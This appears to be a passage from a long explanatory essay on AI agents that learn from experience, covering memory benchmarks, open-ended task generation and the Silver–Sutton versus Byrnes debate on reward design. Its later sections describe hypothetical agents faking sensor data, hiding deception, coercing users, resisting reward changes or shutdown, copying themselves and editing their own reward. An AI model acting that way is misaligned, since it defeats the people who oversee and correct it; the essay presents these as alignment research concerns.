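The best students beat every agent on best score, but this comparison favors the students. For each game, the student figure is the highest score among more than 20 students, while an agent's figure is the average of its best scores in three trials. Opus 5.5 did far better than the average student.

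People also varied their actions more than agents did. In games that stayed the same between attempts, actions in consecutive attempts had a similarity of 0.54 for the three best students and 0.66 for agents, where 1 means identical. After a drop in score, people set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, and agents 22%. This second difference could well be chance, because the students had only 39 drops. The agents in both comparisons also included versions with no memory, so nothing from one attempt could lead those versions to act differently in the next.

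Some agents remembered what had worked without learning why. When the characters and menus changed between attempts but the rules didn't, Claude Sonnet 5's improvement per attempt fell from 4.90 points to 2.23, while Opus 5's fell only from 4.10 to 3.51.

### When old experience gets in the way

Playing the same game repeatedly is a favourable case for memory, because nearly everything in the record is relevant. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks, including web research, software repair and customer service. It combined three models with five ways of storing experience. The agents never saw the correct answers, so they had to judge their attempts from the results of their actions and their own review.

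| How the tasks arrived | Average change in success rate | Runs that beat the same model without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Separate memory for each benchmark | +1.37 points | 34 of 45 |
| One memory, benchmarks in order | +0.75 points | 28 of 45 |
| One memory, all tasks shuffled | +0.90 points | 28 of 45 |

The largest of these gains is only about four more successes in 300 tasks. Experience helped less than in Learn2Play Bench, probably because each task was different and the agents got no reliable score.

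Stored experience slightly lowered GPT-5.4's average under all three conditions, but raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 2.0 to 2.7 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 0.9 to 1.8. Yan and colleagues suggest that a model that often fails fills its memory with failures and can't learn much from them. Three models are too few to establish that. But in Learn2Play Bench, GPT-5 Mini also gained less from a full record than the stronger models did, so learning from notes seems to depend on abilities the model acquired in training.

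Interference also depended on how the agent used its memory. ACE, which puts its lessons into the prompt, raised success by 2.28 points with separate memories but lowered it by 1.26 points when the tasks were shuffled. A-Mem, which looks up relevant entries for each task, raised success by 1.93 points with separate memories and by 2.22 points when the tasks were shuffled.

Looking up experience once may not be enough. *Relevance Does Not Imply Applicability* (2026) tested agents that operate apps for a particular user. The best existing methods used past records to raise the success rate on the first decision, which app to open, from 28.3% to 62.3%. On the 7,140 later actions, those methods did no better than having no history. A new method that selected experience again at every screen improved the later actions by 45% relative to no history.

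### Moving notes into the weights

An agent could also use notes as training material. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*, with small Qwen3 models that answered questions by searching the web. In most experiments, a larger model, DeepSeek-V4, turned the agent's attempts into notes. One copy of the agent read the notes and acted as the teacher. The researchers then trained a student copy to behave the same way without the notes.

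In the version that worked best, training reduces this quantity at every step:

$$D = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Here $p$ is the teacher's probability for each possible output $y$, and $q$ is the student's. If the teacher assigns 90% to "search" and 10% to "answer now", and the student assigns 50% to each, $D$ is 0.37. $D$ is zero when their probabilities are the same.

The trained student then collected new experience, and the cycle started again. With existing methods, the agent improved in the first round but got worse in later ones, sometimes ending up below the original model. Notes about general strategies held up better over repeated rounds than notes full of web addresses and names. Picking relevant notes for each step also helped. The third-round agent answered without looking anything up 64% of the time when the teacher saw the same notes throughout, compared with 0% when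 the notes were chosen for each step.

The last change was to train the student on the teacher's successful attempts instead of having the teacher correct the student's own. With all three changes, the gains persisted over several rounds. The teacher was the same model with notes, so its attempts were probably close to what the student might have done. That would make the result consistent with the evidence that models forget less when they learn from their own output.

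Experience may be more useful to a model when it is stored outside the weights. In *Externalise the Memory*, Tu (2026) trained copies of a model to guide a simulated robot arm towards a cube. The training data came from attempts by a teacher that could consult lessons. Training a copy on the teacher's reasoning and lessons as well as its actions raised the success rate by only one percentage point over training on actions alone. Letting one of the trained copies read the lessons raised its success rate by 34 percentage points.

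Tu's explanation is that the copies learned the average correction from training, while a lesson in the prompt gave them the correction for a particular situation. The comparison is slightly uneven because only the lessons in the prompt came with pictures. On a harder task, reading the lessons added only six points, which could be due to chance.

Some experience may be better stored in a model's weights, and some in its context. *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights* (2026) reports that an agent operating phone apps gained 7.1 points when all its experience went into the weights and 8.0 when it all went into the context. It also found that the parts that helped most in the weights helped least in the context.

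### Can context create new concepts?

Sutton has a deeper objection to learning in context. He told Sequoia Capital's interviewers that a language model forms a great many new concepts while its weights are changing, and that this shouldn't happen just once. Javed added that more context changes only the model's state. The model learned in training how to respond to different states, so in his view a new prompt makes it use what it has already learned.

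Javed gave the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. He said they can't walk at all at first, but can learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet. Their brains replace knowledge that had been true for 20 years.

The medical evidence is less clear. A patient known as IW lost proprioception below the neck at 19, after a viral infection. According to *Control of wrist movement in deafferented man*, he taught himself to control his movements over several years by watching and thinking about them. But his movements never became automatic again. *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference* reports that at 43 he still had to think about every action, even sitting, and that a head cold could force him to bed. Another patient, GL, never walked unaided again, according to *Proprioceptive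 loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements*.

IW moves much as an agent works when it consults its notes at every step. His method works but takes constant attention. His brain also seems to have changed. *The Effect of Chronic Deafferentation on Mental Imagery* (ter Horst, Cole and colleagues, 2012) found that he was worse than other people at imagining movement by feel and better at imagining it visually. But he is only one patient, and losing the signals from his body could explain part of the difference.

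The Learn2Play results only partly answer Javed's argument. The Kimi K3 agent worked out facts that weren't in its weights, but it built them from features it already understood, such as sour and hot. In SynergyCorp, a game about office life, Opus 5 learned which objects on a boss's desk predict what that boss likes. It used this to get the best possible score of 137 with bosses it had never met, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch and scored 67. An agent could name such a pattern and reason with it, and it seems fair to call the pattern a new concept. Text is much less suited to concepts that people can't put into words, such as how to recognise a face or keep a bicycle upright.

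### What would settle it?

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, distinguish failures of memory from failures of capability. A model has a memory failure if it does well with some information in its prompt and badly without it. Training can often fix this. Their method taught a 14-billion-parameter model 50 facts in sequence and kept 88.9% of the benefit of having them in the prompt. If the model still does badly with the information in its prompt, it may lack the capability to use it. Sutton's objection implies that some of these capability failures will persist however much experience the model can read, until its weights are changed.

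A decisive test would need a skill that pretraining hasn't prepared the model for. Javed suggested one for another purpose, which was navigating a drone by echoes. Researchers could give three copies of a pretrained model the same long stream of echoes, actions and collisions, and equal computing power. The first copy would keep its weights fixed but could store the whole stream and write notes about it. The second would update its weights but keep no notes, and the third would update its weights and keep notes.

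The researchers would measure how well each copy flies in unfamiliar rooms, and whether it keeps improving after the stream exceeds its context window. They would also count how many flights each copy needs to learn a related skill, such as telling a curtain from a wall. If the first copy levelled off while the second kept improving, that would be strong evidence for Sutton's view. Learn2Play Bench can't show this, because its scored runs end after ten attempts at most.

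The test would also need a rule about programs, because the first copy could write one that trains a small neural network on the echoes. The language model's weights would stay fixed, but the agent would still form new features by changing the small network's weights.

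## Where would an endless supply of new tasks come from?

An agent stops learning once it has mastered everything its environment contains, whether it stores what it learns in its weights or in notes. An agent that learns from rewards learns nothing from a task it always completes, because all its attempts score the same. AlphaZero avoided this by playing against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did. But most useful work, such as repairing software or cooking, has no opponent, so something else has to keep producing tasks slightly beyond the agent's ability.

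### Novel and learnable

Researchers call a system that could do this forever open-ended. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define the term by means of an observer who watches what the system produces and tries to predict what comes next. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting product number $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system is novel if there is always something harder to predict further ahead:

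$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if seeing more of its products always helps:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

An open-ended system produces things that are both novel and learnable to an observer. Suppose a Go student has studied the first ten versions of a program, and wrongly predicts 40% of version 20's moves and 60% of version 30's. The program is novel because its later versions are harder for the student to predict. It is also learnable if the student's error on version 30 falls to 50% after studying five more versions. Random static on a television is not novel in this sense, because the observer soon learns that it is static and nothing less predictable follows. If the television instead keeps switching to unrelated channels, its output is not learnable,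 because the earlier channels don't help to predict the next one.

Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human observers by this definition. Its successive versions found moves that professionals thought unlikely, and people who studied those moves played better. But AlphaGo could only get better at Go, and presumably even that improvement would end if it reached perfect play.

Hughes and colleagues don't count a language model as open-ended, because it learns from a fixed body of text. An observer who learned that text as well as the model did would eventually find nothing new in its output. No person can learn that much text, so a model can keep surprising people for a long time. They also allow that a model could become open-ended by recombining ideas in its context, if something outside the model checks the results. Claude's mathematical discoveries of 2026, which proof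 checkers confirmed, look like a start on this.

### Curiosity, novelty search and POET

In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2026), a pioneer of neural networks, dates his work on artificial curiosity to 1990. He wanted agents to look for things to learn. In the simplest form, an agent gets a reward when its world model makes a wrong prediction, so it seeks out situations it doesn't understand. Such an agent could watch television static forever, because static is unpredictable. Schmidhuber's later version rewards the agent when its predictions improve, which they can't do for static. He also proposed a pair of agents in which one invents questions for the other to answer.

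Novelty search, a method from research on artificial evolution, drops the goal. It keeps an archive of past behaviours and selects the new ones that differ most from them. This can work better than aiming at the goal. For example, if the corridor that points at a maze's exit is a dead end, a program rewarded for getting closer to the exit will stay there, while one rewarded for reaching new places will leave and may find the exit by accident.

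*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) applied the same idea to tasks. POET keeps a growing set of obstacle courses, each with its own two-legged walker. It makes small random changes to the courses, keeps new ones that look neither too easy nor too hard, and trains a walker on each. It also periodically tries each walker on the other courses, and replaces a course's walker if another does better there. POET produced courses that a walker couldn't learn from scratch, or even through a series of courses leading straight to the hard one. Transferring walkers between courses was essential, because skills learned on one course turned out to be useful on others in ways nobody had planned.

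But POET could vary only the gaps, stumps and roughness of its terrain. Hughes and colleagues expect it to stop making progress once the walkers can cross every terrain it can build.

### Language models as task setters

A programming language can describe far more worlds than POET's settings could, but nearly all of them would be useless for training. Most would be trivial, impossible or slight variations on one another, like kicking a ball into a goal from a thousand positions. Researchers therefore turned to foundation models, large pretrained models such as GPT-4, which have learned something about what people find interesting by training on human writing.

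Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, built a system that invents tasks for a small simulated robot. It starts from three descriptions of tasks and repeats this cycle:

1. A language model reads some similar tasks from the archive, including failures, and proposes a new one in English. In one run, the robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, so the model proposed a bridge with both.
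2. A language model writes the code for the world, the reward and a check for success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and up to five attempts to fix it.
3. A language model compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and throws it out if it isn't interestingly different.
4. DreamerV3 trains on the task, starting from the policy for the most similar task already solved.
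5. If the robot succeeds, the task joins the archive. If it fails, the model can make the task easier and try again, and eventually records it as a failure.

In the run that Faldor and colleagues show in detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed six. After it failed to push a box onto a moving platform, the later platform tasks left out the box. Removing either the archive or the judgement of whether a task was interesting made the tasks significantly less varied. The automatic check for success is a weak point, because it agreed with human judges only 72.7% of the time.

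*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had already used GPT-4 to set tasks in Minecraft. GPT-4's prompt lists what the player is carrying, what is nearby and which tasks have worked so far, and gives the overall aim of "discovering as many diverse things as possible". Suppose GPT-4 proposes making a stone shovel and writes a program to do it. If the game reports that two planks are missing, GPT-4 revises the program. After each attempt, another copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task is done. If it is, the program goes into a library, where later programs can use it. If the task still isn't done after four rounds of revision, Voyager moves on to another.

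Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents compared. It made diamond tools in one run out of three, and in none without its library. In a new world, the library cut the average time to make a diamond pickaxe from 36 rounds to 19. But people had already discovered much of what Voyager explored. GPT-4 had presumably read a great deal about Minecraft, and *VoyagerVision* (2025), a follow-up project, observes that Voyager's instructions steer it towards collecting resources from wood up to diamond.

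### Setting its own exam

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model on problems it set for itself. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one, the input is 3 and the output is 7. The model can then practise predicting the output from the program and the input, or finding an input that gives 7. In a third kind of problem, it has to write the program from several inputs and outputs, and Python checks its answers to all three kinds.

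The same model also gets a reward for setting good problems. If it solves a problem in a share $s$ of its attempts, the reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When the model makes eight attempts at each problem, it earns a reward of 0.875 for proposing one it solves once, 0.5 for one it solves four times, and nothing for one it always or never solves. The formula therefore favours the hardest problems that the model can still occasionally solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. Training then updates the model as both proposer and solver, and the new problems join the examples it uses to propose more.

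These are the average scores on maths and programming tests, next to the best comparable model that had trained on problems chosen by people:

| Starting model | Before | Problems chosen by people | Problems set by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 44.3 | 50.4 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their best model scored 50.4, against 48.6 for the previous best, but the two were trained from different starting models. When both methods started from plain Qwen2.5-7B, training on problems chosen by people scored 1.8 points higher. The result is still strong for a method that needs no outside problems.

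When the researchers trained plain Qwen2.5-7B only to solve problems, not to set them, it still achieved 80% of the full gain, scoring 45.4. So pretraining had already taught it to set reasonable problems. "Zero data" refers only to the training that comes after pretraining. Stronger models also gained more from the method, with improvements of 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 13.2 for one with 14 billion.

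### Evolving programs

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that found the 48-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices, searches for better solutions to a problem a person has set. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how the search works. A programmer supplies instructions, a first program and an evaluator that scores programs. AlphaEvolve takes some programs from its database and uses language models to change them. It runs the new versions, scores them and puts the best correct ones back in the database. It can also evolve several groups of programs separately to keep them varied.

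Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports tests of the AlphaEvolve system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. The system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in 20%. For example, it set a record by arranging 593 spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central sphere without overlapping. It also sped up one step in training Gemini by 23%, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to propose changes, this is a small example of a system speeding up the training of the model it relies on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports successes that include 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants and parts of the design of Google's next AI chip.

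People still do a lot of the work of defining tasks. DeepMind's team could set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar search to the agent itself. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead. In each cycle, the system picks a coding agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. The agent reads the records of its own attempts, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. If the new version can still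 edit code, it joins the archive with its test score.

After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50% of the problems it was tested on from SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, compared with 20% for the first agent. The search did worse when the original agent made all the changes or when only the latest version was kept. The best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored lower than their parents, which a search that kept only improvements would have dropped. The underlying language model stayed the same throughout, so the gains came from changes to the tools and procedures around it. These changes also raised the score of a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19% to 59.5%.

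This works because editing an agent is itself a programming task, so a better programmer makes better edits. But an agent that gets better at judging scientific papers doesn't get better at rewriting itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the system also rewrite the part that decides on improvements. Its accuracy at predicting whether conferences had accepted a paper rose from 0 to 71%, though it started at 0 only because the first agent didn't answer in the required format. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task reached 59%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. It is still impressive that the *Hyperagents* system reached 71% without that adaptation.

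*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well its descendants perform as a group, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task. All these programs can produce a long series of new agents, but people choose the tasks on which the agents compete.

### Generated worlds

In August 2025, Google DeepMind introduced Genie 3, a world model that turns a written description into a three-dimensional scene a person or an agent can move around in. It produces each frame as they move, and a scene stays mostly consistent for a few minutes. Nobody has to program the scene, because Genie 3 learned from recordings how scenes change.

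DeepMind used Genie 3 with SIMA 2, an agent built on Gemini that plays three-dimensional games. SIMA 2 first learned from human demonstrations. It then practised on its own, with Gemini proposing the tasks and scoring the attempts, and the researchers trained a later version on that experience. This worked in Genie 3's worlds as well as in ordinary games. Hughes and colleagues had suggested a similar approach, combining generated worlds with a learned reward to get an endless series of tasks. But a few minutes in a generated world is too short for most of what a person would call a project, and errors in how Genie 3 simulates physics become part of the world the agent learns from.

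*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), like OMNI-EPIC, has a model write training worlds as code. These worlds are steps towards behaviour that the agent couldn't otherwise reach. Choosing the steps is still an unsolved problem, partly because chance can make a task seem suitably difficult. Suppose a door in one world opens on half of all attempts, whatever the agent does. The agent has nothing to learn from the door, but a 50% success rate would normally suggest a task of about the right difficulty. Measuring whether the success rate is rising would reveal the lack of learning, much as an agent with Schmidhuber's second kind of curiosity ignores static.

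### Is synthetic data "a big mistake"?

When Sonya Huang asked on the Sequoia Capital podcast whether synthetic data could replace human text when it runs out, Sutton called the idea "just a big mistake". Javed explained that somebody has to decide which data is worth generating, since it is easy to write a program whose output would make a model worse. Huang suggested using the loss curve to decide. Javed then asked who would generate the data if all the engineers at the big AI companies went on holiday.

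Absolute Zero is a partial answer, because its model would keep writing problems for as long as the computers ran. Its data also counts as experience, though in a very small world, because the model acts, Python returns a result and the model learns from it. That means it isn't synthetic data in the sense Javed and Sutton had in mind. But Javed is right that people made the important choices beforehand. They decided that short Python programs were worth practising on, and they wrote the text that taught the model what a sensible problem looks like.

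OMNI-EPIC is designed to depend on people in the same way. Its name refers to "models of human notions of interestingness". Faldor and colleagues think its judgement could extend well beyond human data as its archive of discoveries grows, but they haven't tested this. If it can't, such a system might keep exploring variations on what people already find interesting and miss a discovery that no one would have thought worth pursuing. Hughes and colleagues see the human bias mainly as an advantage. In a field as large as mathematics, a search without it could produce obscure theorems forever. So these systems still depend on human data, as AlphaProof did, even if experience supplies most of their later training data.

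Sutton also objects that programmed worlds are too small. A simulator won't include the wear in a particular robot's motors or what the person across the table is thinking. Developers would need experts who understand how to fly by echoes before they could generate useful data for Javed's echo-guided drone, whereas a real drone could learn from its own flights.

But to be useful, a simulator only has to be right about the things that matter for the task, and people can build one that is for some physical tasks. The racing drone Swift beat champions after training in a simulator that its designers had corrected with data from real flights. In 2025, researchers at Apple trained a driving policy entirely by having simulated cars drive among copies of themselves for 1.6 billion kilometres, without any recordings of human driving. It beat earlier methods on three standard benchmarks, including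 some based on recorded traffic. The benchmarks were simulated too, so the results don't show how the policy would do on a real street.

When Huang brought up self-driving cars that learn mostly in simulation, Sutton answered that something unexpected will still happen on the road. That is a good reason to keep learning after the simulator, but not to skip it, because a car that learned to brake by trial and error in real traffic would crash while it was learning.

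Javed would rather have agents build their own simulators, as DreamerV3 already does in Minecraft. But an agent's own model is reliable only for the kinds of situation the agent has been in, and the agent most needs new tasks in other kinds. Genie 3 falls between a programmed simulator and an agent's own model, because it is learned but SIMA 2 can't correct it when it is wrong.

Ineffable, the company of Sutton's former student Silver, seems to disagree with Sutton about simulators, because it plans practice on a scale that is hard to imagine outside a simulation. If Sutton is right, Ineffable's superlearner will be limited to what it can learn in a small simulated world.

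### Has any system kept going?

No finite experiment can show that a system will produce novelty forever, so Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness up to a time limit. Their example is AdA, a DeepMind agent that practised in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. AdA kept gaining new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off, because the range of tasks and the agent's network were both too limited.

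The newer systems have mostly had shorter tests:

| System | Length of the test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 160 rounds | Still finding new items |
| OMNI-EPIC, with training | About two dozen tasks in the run shown | Still finding new tasks |
| OMNI-EPIC, without training | 200 rounds | Tasks spread into new areas |
| Absolute Zero | A few hundred training steps | The 3-billion-parameter model levelled off; larger ones kept improving |
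| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 cycles, about two weeks | Unknown whether it would have continued |
| Hyperagents | 100 cycles | Improved, on fixed tasks |

Faldor and colleagues make the strongest claim, that OMNI-EPIC kept creating interesting new tasks "for as long as we could afford to run it". To measure this, they counted tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, that the robot eventually solved, and that a language model rated as interesting compared with earlier ones. The count rose throughout. But a language model had also proposed the tasks and filtered out the dull ones, so the measure probably shares any blind spot such models have. In the 200-round run, the researchers didn't train the robot but assumed it would succeed at every task, which removes the most likely reason for progress to stall. Zhang and colleagues are more cautious about *Hyperagents*, and write that their results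 don't yet establish unbounded improvement.

Researchers could apply the definition by Hughes and colleagues more directly by training a separate network to predict the tasks. They could show it the first 100 and check whether task 300 is harder for it to predict than task 200. Then they could show it another 100 and check whether task 300 has become easier to predict. They would have to repeat this over a much longer run, since a system that is about to stall can pass the test early on. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) notes that only a handful of recent papers have tried to define open-endedness formally, so it isn't surprising that each project still uses its own measure.

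AlphaEvolve has probably stayed productive the longest of these systems, with new results in several sciences a year after its release. People keep bringing it new tasks, so it hasn't run out.

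## What would such an agent be rewarded for, and could people correct it?

AlphaEvolve needs a person to write a program that scores its solutions. An agent that learns for a lifetime would need a score for everything it does. When Patel asked Sutton what the reward should be, Sutton said it was arbitrary. For a chess player it is winning, and for a squirrel it might be getting nuts. He would also reward the agent for improving its understanding of its environment. Anyone building an agent to work for people has to choose a specific reward, even though a theory of learning can leave it open.

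Silver and Sutton point out that many real-world measurements could serve as rewards, such as profit, exam results and energy consumption. They cite an argument that maximising even one of these could produce broad intelligence, because a simple goal in a complex world can require many skills. But an agent rewarded only for profit won't reliably help someone learn Spanish, so they outline a reward that users can adjust.

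### Two levels of reward

In their sketch, a neural network observes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and turns them into a single number, the reward. The agent learns to maximise this number. Meanwhile, the user reports how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the reward network to make the agent's behaviour more satisfying. If $\phi$ stands for the reward network's weights and $F$ for the user's feedback, one way to write this two-level optimisation is

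$$\max_\phi F(\pi_\phi), \qquad \pi_\phi = \arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_\phi(t)\Big]$$

where $r_\phi(t)$ is the reward at time $t$ and $\pi_\phi$ is the policy that earns the most of it.

One of their examples is a user who asks the agent to "improve my fitness". They give no numbers, but suppose the network settles on this daily reward:

$$r = 0.2\,(70-H) + 0.5\,S + 0.3\,N$$

Here $H$ is the user's resting heart rate in beats per minute, $S$ is hours of sleep and $N$ is thousands of steps. The agent earns 5 points if the user has a resting heart rate of 70, sleeps seven hours and walks 5,000 steps. If its advice brings these to 65 beats per minute, 7.5 hours and 8,000 steps, the agent earns 7.15 points.

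The agent could also get the user up an hour early every day to walk another 6,000 steps. The lost sleep subtracts 0.5 points and the steps add 1.8, so the reward rises even if the user is exhausted. The user complains, and training raises the weight on sleep from 0.5 to 2.5. The early walk now lowers the reward by 0.7 points, so the agent stops recommending it. Silver and Sutton expect this kind of correction, which is why they think a little human data could guide a lot of autonomous learning.

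Changing the weights doesn't prevent every trick. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, imagines an agent that attaches the user's step tracker to a paint shaker. If the tracker counts 40,000 steps, they add 12 points, and the agent gains by faking steps as long as steps have any positive weight. A more sophisticated network might detect that the user's heart rate never rises while the tracker is counting steps, but the agent would still gain from any trick the network failed to detect.

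The scheme may also need more human data than it appears to. A network trained only on heart rates and step counts has no information about what a person means by fitness. The obvious solution is to build the reward network from a pretrained language model, but then human text would shape the agent's goals even if the agent itself never learned from any.

### The case for correction

Silver and Sutton argue that an agent that keeps learning can adapt when hardware breaks or a pandemic changes how people live, while a fixed system may carry on as before. It could also recognise that it is upsetting people and change its behaviour. But it will change only if their distress lowers its reward or its expectation of future reward.

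They also think people can correct a bad reward step by step. If an agent told to make paperclips starts to alarm people, the reward network can change before the agent uses up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for one another when someone exploits those goals, but concede that such corrections don't guarantee perfect alignment.

Their remaining argument is that slow real-world experiments may limit how fast AI improves itself. A new drug still needs trials, however quickly an AI designs it. But AI research happens mostly on computers, so slow experiments would limit self-improvement less than most other kinds of progress. They would also do little to slow an agent that learns in simulation, which is how Silver's company plans to train its agents.

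The paper admits that learning from experience will increase some risks. People have fewer chances to intervene when an agent acts on its own for months, and an agent that moves away from human data and ways of thinking may be harder to interpret.

### Planning around the user

Byrnes researches how to align reinforcement-learning agents of roughly this kind. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents, not language models, are the future of powerful AI, but he disputes that anyone knows how to make the agents care about people.

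His main argument concerns agents that plan well. Suppose the fitness agent compares three plans for the next year, with the rewards from the example above:

| Plan | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Improve the user's fitness | 2,610 |
| Fake the steps until the user notices after ten days, then improve the user's fitness | 2,693 |
| Fake the steps and hide it all year | 5,658 |

To choose the last plan, the agent only has to predict that the user would change the reward, and to count that change as a loss. It doesn't need to dislike the user. The same reasoning favours pressuring the user into reporting satisfaction, or preventing anyone from changing the reward network. In Byrnes's most extreme version, the agent forces the user to do endless cardio training under threat of death.

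He thinks two-level optimisation doesn't solve this, because it only chooses among possible rewards, and choosing better won't help if a capable agent could exploit all of them. Silver and Sutton suggest that their scheme can also be viewed as making the user's feedback the agent's overall goal, but that gives the agent a direct reason to control the feedback.

Developers already deal with rewards that go wrong. Byrnes mentions a boat-racing agent that scored points by spinning in circles while on fire. Its developers could switch it off, change the reward or the game, and train it again. He expects this method to keep working, and to make a lot of money, until agents are good enough at planning to treat the off switch as an obstacle. He also thinks developers who fix every failure they see may mistake the absence of visible failures for success.

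A second problem arises even if the reward is right. An agent chooses plans with its value function, which can be wrong about plans unlike any it has tried. The reward that follows normally corrects the estimate, but the correction may come too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or edited its own reward. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug because of values they have already learned, even though their brains would reward them for taking it. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that blocks the reward. This is good for the person, but if an agent avoided its reward in the same way, the programmer who designed that reward would have lost control of the agent.

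Trial and error works only if the errors are survivable. If each new kind of plan has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something irreversible, the chance of getting through 1,000 of them safely is 37%. A planning agent could make the odds worse by choosing to act when nobody can stop it.

Developers could reward only short-term results, so that an agent wouldn't be rewarded for a year-long deception. Byrnes notes that another group at DeepMind has studied a related approach, called MONA. But an agent that looks only an hour ahead can't plan a year of training either, and long-term goals are one of the main attractions of Silver and Sutton's proposal.

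Byrnes makes a strong case that the two-level scheme doesn't solve the problem. His further claim, that an agent of this kind that seems friendly would almost certainly be pretending, is less well supported. He infers it from how the algorithms work, without an experiment, and his own point about value functions means that a trained agent may not pursue its reward as single-mindedly as the table suggests. He thinks a reward that produces real compassion probably exists, because something in the human brain produces it, but he also thinks nobody knows how to write that reward down.

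### Answers to Byrnes

In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said he didn't claim to have the answers and that making such a system safe would take an enormous amount of research. He suggested that an agent with the overall goal of supporting human well-being would change its behavior once making paperclips began to distress people. Byrnes replies that the agent could also reduce the signs of distress by coercing people or altering them. Byrnes asked Silver and Sutton for pseudocode of a reward function that others could look for flaws in, and neither seems to have published any.

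Silver gave a more practical answer in WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026). Ineffable will develop its agents in simulations, where researchers can see how the agents treat others, including less intelligent ones. This reduces the risk of irreversible mistakes, because a disaster in a simulation harms nobody outside it. Researchers can also compare many rewards this way. But good behaviour in a simulation is weak evidence of how an agent would behave elsewhere if it benefits from cooperating there or can tell that someone is watching. Researchers would learn more by giving agents chances to gain from harming weaker ones when nobody seems to be watching.

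A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that companies will have to solve the problem anyway, because an agent that games its reward produces fake research and broken code. Byrnes replied with the example of an owner who tells an agent to make a billion dollars, and presses a reward button only once the money is in the bank and checks have found nothing wrong. The agent would do useful work without caring about its owner, until it became able to seize the button. He thinks the method would fail much earlier for alignment research, because a bad argument can persuade people, and there is no test like a bank balance to show that it was wrong.

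### Work without an automatic judge

Much ordinary work has a milder form of the same difficulty. No program can check whether a report answered the right question, and asking people to score everything is slow. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by learning from what users do with an agent's output.

Echo was tested on code completion at Tencent Cloud, where more than 10,000 people a day used the tool, making an average of 273 requests each. For example, a developer might be writing a function that averages a list, and the model suggests dividing the total by the number of items. The developer adds a check for empty lists and moves on. Echo then finds the code that originally surrounded the cursor and treats whatever is now between those two parts as the right answer. A larger language model cuts this down to the piece the developer needed at that moment, and automatic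 checks discard samples with errors or passwords. The completion model then learns to predict the trimmed code with the usual next-token loss.

Dong and colleagues trained a model with about 7 billion parameters on 50,000 of these samples:

| Users | Suggestions accepted, before and after | Share of code written by the model, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent Cloud developers | 25.7%, 35.7% | 35.2%, 38.3% |
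| External users | 25.0%, 37.6% | 36.1%, 40.6% |

The external result is more convincing because the training data came from Tencent Cloud's developers. Echo also teaches the model when to suggest nothing, which can raise the acceptance rate without improving the code. That can't be the whole explanation, since the model's share of the code rose too. In a separate test on Python, performance generally improved as the data grew from 30,000 to 200,000 samples.

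Acceptance doesn't prove the code was good. Dong and colleagues warn that a developer's final version may be a quick hack, and that a bug the developer overlooks can become part of the training target. They also expect difficulties with projects that last weeks, where it is hard to tell which suggestion contributed to the result, and with creative work that has no single right answer.

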